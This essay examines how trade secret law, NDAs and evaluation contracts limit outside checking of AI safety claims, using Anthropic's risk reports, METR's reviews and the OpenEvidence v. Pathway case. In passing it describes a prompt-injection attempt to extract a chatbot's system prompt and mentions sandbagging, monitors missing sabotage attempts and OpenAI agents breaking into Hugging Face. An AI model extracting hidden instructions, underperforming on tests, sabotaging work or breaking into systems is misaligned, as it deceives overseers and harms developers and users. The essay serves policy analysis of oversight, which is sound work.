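# Trade secrets, confidentiality agreements and the independent verification of AI safety claims

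## What a safety claim is and what it takes to check one

A safety claim is an AI developer's statement that a model, or the developer's own practice, keeps a stated risk below a stated level. Companies that build the most capable models publish such claims. A company may state, for instance, that its model would give little help to somebody making a biological weapon, or that its staff would notice if the model sabotaged their work. Customers, insurers, governments and the public have good reason to check these claims, but most cannot, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and keeps much of it confidential, partly to protect its business.

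### One claim and the evidence behind it

One example of a safety claim comes from the *Risk Report* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in August 2026. Anthropic stated that its models were speeding up its own AI research, but not enough to cross a threshold it had set for itself. SiliconANGLE quoted the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" and reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

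The worry behind the threshold is that a model able to do much of AI research could help build a better model, which could do still more of it, until people can no longer follow or control what happens. Experts disagree about how seriously to take this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who expect full automation and a rapid rise in capabilities, and others who see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

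Anyone checking the factor of two in the acceleration claim has to decide what counts as progress, how to measure it and which earlier period to compare it with. The developer can also change the definition. The August report came with a reworded threshold, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found harder to parse than the old one, though acceptable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that what companies publish about the risk of losing control of AI is mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, meaning those at or near the state of the art.) The acceleration claim is more precise than most, since it at least contains a number.

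By February 2026, Anthropic's models scored so near the top on most of its tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer show the limits of their ability. As evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was then assessing, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey. Its key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even if all 16 participants had chosen it, the true chance could have been 1% or 49%. Five participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the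 five had never directly answered the question.

Anyone could read about the five in a document Anthropic published with the model. The range of possible answers and the missing reply became known only because Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and answered its queries. METR considered the survey weak evidence but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied mostly on evidence from outside the company: its own tests of the model, and months of public use without a credible report that anyone had used the model to automate a dangerous science.

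There was much more to look at for the August claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it see. The list includes records of both main stages of training (pretraining, in which a model learns from a mass of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scored attempts), the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. A company can also improve its models faster by buying more chips, so without the computing records nobody could tell whether faster improvement came from extra chips or from AI's help.

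Incident logs are more useful for checking whether the safeguards that a claim assumes were running than for measuring the speed of research. Anthropic's August report includes a case in which a safeguard was not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in the filters lasted eleven months and that Anthropic lowered the assessment it had given itself in February. Outsiders could not have discovered the gap themselves.

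### Querying, inspecting and reading

The simplest thing an outsider can do is query the model, sending inputs and reading outputs as a customer does. This is called black-box access, and outside assessments are mostly limited to it, according to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025; GPAI is general-purpose AI). Queries can prove that a model can do something, but they are much worse at proving that it cannot, because the tester may have prompted it badly or run out of time, and the model may behave differently in real use.

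Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) had ten business days to query it and could see its written reasoning. METR used that time on a small number of tasks, including a restricted version of a contest in training a language model quickly. For the rest of its assessment, it relied on Anthropic for scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. Waiting for a public release does not solve the problem, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too.

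Black-box access has a more basic limit for the acceleration claim, because a model's answers cannot show how fast a company moves. The public also cannot query one of the models covered in the August report, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and keeps for internal use. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

White-box access means access to a model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and to its internal activity as it runs. Grey-box access gives part of this. Tlaie and Farrell describe how testers with more than black-box access can look for the internal features that cause a behaviour, push the model's activity in a chosen direction and watch how the answers change, or search for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. They argue that such work can expose harmful abilities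 that a model does not display in ordinary use, though they grant that even developers have limited insight into what goes on inside. Inspecting Model 2 might help to show whether it was holding back on research tests, but it would not show how many researchers use the model or how much sooner their experiments finish.

That leaves documents and interviews, which matter most for this claim. A small METR team spent eleven weeks on the question between August and October 2026 and reported its results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). The team reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It worked entirely from these sources. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased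 models, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out.

The private version of the August report gave METR information that querying the models could not have revealed. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

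Even with the documents, an expert could not say for certain which side of the line Anthropic was on. In METR's main analysis, scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Interviews were no more conclusive. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but this is different from how fast models improve, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

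Reviewers who rely on documents also depend on whoever supplies them, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, mentions another weakness: documents record how a system's designers meant it to work, which may differ from how it runs. In the case of the contractor chats, for example, a reviewer who read only the description of the filters would have thought they were switched on.

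### Assertion, delegated verification and public verification

A company that publishes a conclusion but withholds the evidence has made a bare assertion. The assertion may be true and carefully reached, but readers have only the company's word for it. Delegated verification improves on this by having a trusted party review the confidential evidence and report a conclusion. With public verification, any competent reader can repeat the check from published evidence without trusting anyone's judgement.

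Readers mostly had to rely on METR's check of the acceleration claim. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. The rest allowed some public checking. METR had tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputed this without any access to the company, using a model in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. Part of the gain then comes from the extra computing power, and AI's direct share in this model falls below half. The objection is reasonable, but readers cannot fully judge between the two estimates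 because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence METR used to weigh the rival explanations.

Researchers disagree about how far delegated verification can replace public verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with deep access to non-public information should verify developers' claims, at several formal levels of assurance. It argues that public disclosure alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable but wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outside scientists would then have to trust only that an evaluator is not lying, and could form their own view of the hard judgement calls. They could also tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one, which is difficult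 if evaluators publish only their verdicts.

Few people do this checking. Among non-profit evaluators, METR appears most often in these disputes, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). SecureBio works on biological risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names a commercial evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, alongside SecureBio and METR, and announces that a METR team has begun to receive access like an employee's. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test models. Uninvited researchers such as Tadepalli have no agreement with the developer and work from whatever is public.

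### Why evidence stays confidential

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret, though statutes add detail to this definition. A method for training a model could qualify. The law lets the holder sue people who take or leak the secret, but it does not stop the holder from disclosing it.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a person from revealing specified information. An employee or evaluator who signs one may have to keep information confidential even if trade secret law would not protect it.

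An evaluation contract sets what an outside evaluator may see, do and publish. It may let the developer remove passages before publication (a redaction right) or stop the evaluator's report from being published (a publication veto). Anthropic held both rights over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of its August report. It used neither. These facts are public because METR printed them. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually give evaluators access through custom contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

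Developers withhold some safety evidence for commercial reasons and some because publishing it would be dangerous. A full account of how a model's filters work would help the people the filters are meant to stop, and the Frontier Model Forum warns against publishing that kind of detail. Anthropic says it doesn't share everything because some information could be useful to malicious actors and some, such as facts about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

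Security is another reason, since every outsider with access is one more target. Tlaie and Farrell count theft of the model, manipulation and data leaks among the risks of remote evaluation, and expect states to be among the attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to query public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses.

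Privacy matters because incident logs can contain real users' conversations, and a company can hardly publish sixteen colleagues' survey answers in full without revealing who said what. National security also matters in some fields, since tests that concern nuclear or biological weapons may draw on classified knowledge that neither the developer nor the evaluator is free to publish.

These reasons are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic described its redactions in the November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing that information protects the company's lead, but it is also a safety measure if one thinks that faster AI research is the danger. An outsider cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

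When outsiders cannot check a claim, it matters whether the obstacle is a law, a contract or somebody's choice. In the acceleration case, all three seem to have played some part. Trade secret law did not require Anthropic to hide its figures, but it supplied a motive, because a secret loses its protection once the owner publishes it. The contract allowed Anthropic to redact, and Anthropic chose to redact most of the best evidence. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a part in Anthropic's governance, could have requested an outside review of the August report and had not done so. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. But a METR employee who wanted to publish the missing figures today would be restricted by a contract and might be taken to court for breaking it. Legislators can change the law and evaluators can bargain for better contract terms, but where the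 only obstacle is a company's own choice, somebody has to persuade or compel the company.

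## Which safety information is a trade secret

When a company calls a piece of safety evidence a trade secret, it makes a legal claim that a court could reject. In the United States, the claim would usually fall under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) or a state's version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted. In the European Union, it would fall under the national laws that implement Directive 2016/943.

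### The legal test

The federal definition, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers almost any financial, scientific or technical information, including methods, procedures and code, so subject matter alone rarely determines whether safety information is a trade secret. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, the information must also actually be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have independent economic value because it is secret.

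Information fails the secrecy condition if people who could profit from it generally know it or could readily find it out by proper means. Reasonable measures to keep information secret need not be perfect. According to Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), courts give great deference to passwords, other security measures and contracts that restrict users, though some have held that a software company loses protection for features any user can plainly see.

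Whether safety evidence qualifies as a trade secret depends mostly on its economic value. Under the statute, the information must be valuable because it is kept secret from someone else who could profit from disclosing or using it. On the most natural reading, it is not enough that a document would embarrass the company, alarm its customers or attract regulators.

The Uniform Act's test is nearly the same. Under its official commentary, the results of expensive research proving that a process does not work can also be a trade secret. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, omits from its definition the requirement that the information not be readily discoverable, so owners can establish a secret slightly more easily there. Under the EU Directive, information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information neither know it nor can easily get it, it has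 commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully controlling it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The owner of a trade secret can sue only for misappropriation, which under the DTSA takes two main forms. One is acquiring the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. The other is disclosing or using it without consent, when the person obtained it improperly or knew that it came through somebody who owed such a duty. A newspaper that prints leaked training figures could therefore face a claim even though it never promised the developer anything.

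A trade secret owner who wins a lawsuit can obtain an injunction and damages for its losses and the defendant's gains. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice the amount of those damages. Stealing trade secrets can also be a federal crime.

Independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful. In the leading case, *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court held that federal patent law left room for Ohio's trade secret law. It reasoned in part that a trade secret is much weaker than a patent, because a rival may invent the same thing alone or buy the product and work backward to the method. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), from an American Bar Association handbook, notes that every state's trade secret law permits reverse engineering. But a contract can forbid it, and Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* points out that courts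 enforce such terms.

European law also has a public-interest exception. Article 5 of the Directive requires courts to dismiss a claim if the defendant was exercising freedom of expression and information, or revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. It also covers workers' necessary disclosures to their representatives and the protection of other legally recognised legitimate interests. The DTSA has no such general exception, only a narrower immunity for certain confidential reports and court filings. Even in Europe, somebody who leaked that a model had nearly crossed a company's voluntary threshold might struggle to show that this was wrongdoing, and would probably have to rely on freedom of expression.

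### Six kinds of safety information

Model weights are the easiest case, because a rival who had them could run the model without paying to train it, and developers guard them closely. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, says that the weights of frontier models easily qualify as trade secrets. A developer keeps this protection when it sells access to a model, because customers receive only the model's answers, but loses it by publishing the weights, as Meta has done with some of its Llama models.

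A new testing method can qualify too, since the statute expressly lists methods and procedures. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, imagines a highly efficient safety test that a competitor could rebuild from its basic premise alone. The developer could then lawfully withhold everything about the test, and readers would see the result but be unable to judge how good the test was. Most tests are probably not like this. One that applies familiar techniques to public benchmarks has little to protect. A developer might sensibly hide the questions so that future models cannot train on them, but that alone would not make them a trade secret.

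Total training compute may or may not qualify as a trade secret. Hattingh lists compute among the information that could meet the definition, and a rival who knew the total could compare it with the model's scores to see how efficiently the developer trains. But the rival would learn little about how the developer achieved that efficiency, competitors may be able to estimate the total well enough, and it loses value as the model ages. A court would probably protect a breakdown of current spending by research area more readily than the compute total for last year's model.

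Whether a dangerous-capability score can be a trade secret depends largely on whether outsiders can use the model. Suppose a developer measures how well a model answers questions about making pathogens. If the model is on sale and the test is public, anyone competent can produce roughly the same score, unless the developer's filters block the questions. Nobody outside the company can do this with an unreleased model, and Hattingh argues that even the fact that a developer has reached a capability could be a trade secret. That is plausible for a score in coding or AI research, but it is harder to see what a competitor would gain commercially from a pathogen score. The better reason for withholding details of a pathogen score is that they might help somebody make a weapon, which trade secret law was not written to prevent.

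The record of a training mistake usually contains both technical findings and information about how the mistake affected the model's safety. Suppose a change to the training procedure taught a model to conceal its errors. Knowing which change did this could save a competitor months of work, and a company's knowledge of failed approaches can qualify as a trade secret. Knowing that the mistake happened and what it did to the model's safety is much less useful to a competitor. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters was a deployment failure, not a training failure, but it is an example of this second kind of information because no rival could build a better product from knowing about it. A company might want to hide such a gap to protect its reputation or avoid liability, but neither aim would make the information a trade secret.

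The mere fact that a model nearly crossed a risk threshold has the weakest claim to trade secret protection, at least if the threshold concerns weapons. Anthropic's threshold for the speed of AI research is a harder case. A competitor who learned that AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress might put more money into the same approach, so the fact has some commercial value, and the data behind it would have more. But the conclusion stops being secret once the developer or its evaluator publishes it, as METR did in this case.

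Developers' legal grounds for withholding information are therefore strongest for weights and methods, which mostly specialists could examine, and weakest for the results and incidents that a general reader would most want to know about. These are predictions, since no court appears to have ruled on any of the six kinds of information as safety evidence.

### Getting a secret out of a model by asking

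An outsider might also try to get hidden information from the model itself. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, whose chatbot answers doctors' medical questions, sued a Canadian rival, Pathway Medical, and a central question in the case was whether getting information this way counts as improper means.

The alleged secret was the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, which users normally do not see. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accused Pathway's co-founder, Louis Mullie, of registering with the credentials of a medical professional in Florida and then trying dozens of times to trick the chatbot into revealing the prompt. In one attempt, Mullie allegedly asked about a drug's side effects, told the chatbot to forget the question, and asked what instructions it had received. Security specialists call this technique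 prompt injection.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) replied that OpenEvidence had not identified a secret. OpenEvidence had compared its prompt to a brain, a blueprint and a crown jewel but had not shown it to the judge, even under seal, and some companies, including Anthropic, publish theirs. Pathway also argued that it had obtained nothing, because the chatbot kept answering that the questions were outside its scope. Finally, it argued that the statute does not cover attempts. Misappropriation does require acquisition, disclosure or use, but the DTSA allows an injunction against threatened misappropriation, which OpenEvidence had also alleged.

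In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, written shortly after OpenEvidence sued, Camilla Hrdy (2025), a law professor at Rutgers, thought the claim would initially look very strong. Hrdy doubted that accepting a website's standard terms of use puts a customer under a duty of confidentiality under trade secret law. OpenEvidence would therefore have to prove improper means, and the alleged impersonation and the breach of its terms would both help.

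*Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a case about insurance quotes, would also help developers. According to Tishler, the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper, even though anyone could look up a quote by hand. Developers can make a similar argument about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers.

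Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, suggest that a court might rule either way on prompt injection. If a user with legitimate credentials can get an AI system's instructions just by asking, the instructions may be readily ascertainable and so not a trade secret. A court might instead find the technique improper, especially where it breaks the terms of use, or treat it as ordinary reverse engineering.

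The litigation ended without resolving the legal question. Doximity, a larger company that OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence reserved the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. It soon settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). In May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision that directly addressed extracting secrets through a model's answers. OpenEvidence and Doximity also settled in October 2026, according to Hughes (2026), *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

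In its complaint, OpenEvidence called benchmarking a rival's model a widely accepted practice and compared it to a soda maker tasting a competitor's drink. It compared prompt injection to sneaking in to get the recipe. On that view, a researcher who measures how often a model gives dangerous answers takes nothing secret. A researcher runs a greater risk by extracting hidden safety instructions, registering under a false identity, or sending queries on a scale that could reproduce the model. Measuring dangerous answers might still break the terms of use, which is a separate legal problem.

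### Does the law prevent checking?

Trade secret law seems to support the argument that nobody outside a company can check its safety evidence, because that evidence is secret and the law protects secrets.

The first premise is true of much safety evidence in the everyday sense of "secret", but it is false if it means that all of this evidence consists of trade secrets, as the six items show. The second premise is true only in a limited sense, because the law protects secrets only against misappropriation. The conclusion also requires a third premise, that an owner cannot let an outsider see a secret without giving up the protection.

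That premise is wrong. Disclosing or using a trade secret is misappropriation only if the owner has not consented, and a company that shows its secret to somebody bound by an NDA has taken a reasonable measure to protect it. Companies routinely show secrets to suppliers and possible buyers under NDAs. Anthropic did not lose any trade secrets in its August report by giving METR the private version. The argument is therefore not a sound objection to delegated verification.

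It does better against public verification, since publishing a secret ends its protection for good. Even so, the choice to publish is the owner's.

The obstacle to checking must therefore come from something other than the rule against misappropriation itself. One source is contracts, since an NDA can cover a score or an incident that would fail the statutory test for a trade secret. Rutgers Law, summarising an article by Hrdy, says that trade secret law combined with restrictive terms of use will also affect governments trying to find out how models work.

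When a transparency law lets developers redact trade secrets, the definition of a trade secret determines how much the public can read.

The threat of a lawsuit can discourage people who would probably win. Pathway said that OpenEvidence was demanding access to Pathway's source code and internal communications, and the destruction of its products, based on one fifteen-minute chat. Doximity accused OpenEvidence of using the courts to stifle fair competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). Both companies were defendants, and OpenEvidence made serious allegations of its own. But a university researcher or small non-profit would have more trouble than Doximity paying for years of litigation, even with a good defence.

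Finally, trade secret law lets the owner refuse to show the information to anyone, whereas an inventor who wants a patent has to publish the invention. Article 5 protects people who have already obtained or disclosed information, but it gives nobody a right to see it. The reply to the argument is therefore correct, but an outsider still needs the developer's consent unless some other law compels access.

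### Why protect secrets, and why firms claim too many

The usual argument for protection is that a company will spend less on a discovery if competitors can take it for nothing. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* notes that the Supreme Court in *Kewanee* expected trade secret law to encourage invention in areas that patents do not reach. Much of AI may fall into those areas. Written Description explains that patent offices may treat algorithms as abstract ideas, that an application can become public after 18 months, and that a developer would find it hard to detect a rival secretly using a patented training method.

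Trade secret theft costs American companies billions of dollars a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets*, and employees, competitors and foreign governments are among those responsible. Tishler reports Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to extract its abilities. Tishler also compares the reported cost of developing GPT-5, more than $2 billion, with about $6 million for DeepSeek's R1, a model that OpenAI says was built partly on ChatGPT's answers. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because the smaller figure covers only the marginal computing cost of training. But copying could discourage investment even if it saved far less than these figures suggest.

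Trade secret protection can also help outsiders who want to check a claim. In *Kewanee* the Court reasoned that without it, owners would be less willing to license their secrets and would spend more on guarding them. A developer that could not sue an evaluator for misusing its secrets would have a similar reason to refuse access to all evaluators.

None of this justifies overclaiming, which means asserting trade secret protection for information that would fail the legal test. Hattingh explains that overclaiming is likely in AI because the definition of a trade secret is so broad that a company can nearly always argue for protection, and often only a court can confirm whether the argument is right. Until a court rules, the company has a strong incentive to act as though it is right, because releasing a real secret can't be undone, while withholding something that isn't a secret usually does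 the company little harm.

Hattingh notes that companies in other fields have claimed trade secrecy when pressed to disclose information such as the chemicals used in fracking, the ingredients of cigarettes and figures on workforce diversity. Some of those claims may have been sound. Nobody can say how common overclaiming is in AI, because outsiders would need to see the redacted passages to judge. A cautious company might also withhold too much without meaning to deceive anyone.

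Courts examine trade secret claims when an owner sues. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a case brought by Elon Musk's AI company, because asking a new employee about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. The Massachusetts decisions that Pathway cited against OpenEvidence also require owners to describe their secrets clearly enough for a lay person to understand. By contrast, a developer that blacks out a paragraph of a voluntary safety report does not have to tell a judge what it removed, and perhaps no one will ever ask it to.

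## What evaluation contracts let evaluators see and publish

An evaluator who wants more access to a model than paying customers get has to sign a contract with the developer. The contract can require the evaluator to keep facts confidential even if trade secret law would not protect them, and it determines which findings the public can read and how much of the evidence is published with them. To see how these clauses work, suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer's monitoring software misses one in five of a model's attempts to sabotage its work. The figure is invented, but evaluators do look for this kind of weakness.

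### What each clause does to a finding

Most of the other clauses in an evaluation contract depend on its definition of confidential information. The widest definition covers anything the company has not published, and METR accepted that wording for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how models behave, describes a similar clause that covers intellectual property and other non-public information. An unpublished miss rate of one in five would fall under either clause, although a court might well doubt that a rival could profit from knowing it.

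Anthropic has since announced a narrower definition for METR. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic can require cuts only in categories set beforehand, such as text that reproduces confidential intellectual property verbatim. But Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls into one of these categories, so it would make the final decision in a dispute over the miss rate.

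The scope of access determines what evaluators can find, and those who can only query the finished model cannot test the monitor. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in scheming (a model's covert efforts to subvert its developer), argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version come too late. Its reasons are that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model. Its example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development than the version outsiders would normally test.

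Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's, are meant to fix this. Anthropic has given six METR staff company hardware, a workspace and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment team. It withholds customer data, communications with its lawyers, and the architecture of its models. Anthropic's reasons for withholding the architecture are that evaluators also work with other companies and might leak it by accident, and that it seldom bears on risk. When it does, Anthropic's staff can seek approval to share it. At OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so if OpenAI refused a request for the monitoring logs, readers could at least learn of the refusal.

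Advance review lets the developer read the report before publication, which can improve it. After comments from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved the method of an experiment, and they state that none of their conclusions changed. Advance review also gives the developer time to repair the monitor, which is good for safety but may make the published criticism look out of date. A related problem came up when Anthropic planned to revise its February 2026 risk report, which METR had already reviewed. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the revisions, with an appendix on the differences. Without the original, readers would not have known what METR first objected to.

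A developer with a redaction right can remove the miss rate, the logs that support it, or both. Readers might then learn only that the monitor misses some attempts, not whether it misses one in five or one in five thousand.

A publication veto, or a requirement that the company approve the text, can stop the whole report, and the public may never learn that anybody tested the monitor. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had worked under an NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Anthropic held a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues as late as October 2026.

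Another clause restricts what evaluators can publish from conversations with employees. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if an engineer mentions that the monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. There is a decent case for the rule, since employees misremember things and may talk more freely if nobody will quote them. But outsiders often learn from conversations what the documents leave out, and the rule lets the company decide whether such a fact is published when no other evidence of it exists. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

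The right to disclose redactions limits the damage the other clauses can do. METR's approach to risk assessment, published in October 2026, allows it to reveal whether a company used its redaction right and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. The second disclosure is a materiality statement. METR had already included one in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which stated that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Such statements can be awkward to write. In the November assessment, METR found it hard to describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

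Restrictions on working for rivals affect who can check a finding. Anthropic requires METR's embedded team to keep its work from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This makes a leak less likely, but a METR colleague who had seen a better monitor elsewhere could not examine the evidence and point out that a result of one in five was unusually bad.

Payment may influence which problems an evaluator looks for and how hard it looks, even though it doesn't remove anything from a report. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company says pooled or government money would be better. Neither source of money exists yet. Anthropic's definition of independence rules out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.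 Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and lends it devices and desks. Anthropic is discussing trials in which non-profits such as METR would pay for part of the embedded work.

### The terms side by side

METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude show how few rights and how little access an evaluator could once expect. METR later said that nobody should regard that work as an audit. It had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to influence a decision to release a model. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4 tests said that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and had no access to the version that OpenAI released.

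| Agreement | What the evaluator could see | The company's control over publication | What the evaluator could disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude | For GPT-4, early versions only, without fine-tuning | NDA, with no right to publish findings | No agreed right |
| METR on GPT-5 (August 2025) | The model before release, with its written reasoning | NDA; OpenAI had to approve the report | That OpenAI's approval was required |
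| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) | Information about AI agents used inside four companies | Redaction | Whether redacted information mattered |
| Jurkovic and colleagues (20 October 2026) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction of any part | Whether Anthropic used these rights |
| METR on Anthropic's research (November 2026), following METR's October principles | Extensive internal data and the private risk report | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
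| METR's embedded team at Anthropic (announced 15 October 2026), per 春夏冬 | Close to what Anthropic's risk team sees, minus a few categories | No veto; redaction in set categories, which Anthropic interprets | What access it really had, and whether the redactions were justified |
| Transluce at OpenAI (November 2026) | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Refused requests, and any meaningful effect on conclusions |
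| Apollo at OpenAI (November 2026), per Mowshowitz | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Redaction of confidential information; attestation for facts from staff | The effect of redactions and refused attestations |

Evaluators have clearly gained rights since the GPT-4 tests, though not steadily. Jurkovic and colleagues were still subject to a veto five months after METR published the *Frontier Risk Report*, because Anthropic had engaged them before announcing the new terms. The November assessment also appeared after that announcement, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, not just information in set categories.

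Evaluators given generous access are not always free to publish. Anthropic gave SecureBio the unredacted February report, 110 pages of additional material and answers to more than 70 questions over two months, but could still veto or redact the resulting review.

Under Transluce's agreement, its staff will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish any results about such models. Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise during internal use. If the faulty monitor in the example watched only an internal model, Transluce could not make the problem public, but it could report it to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings.

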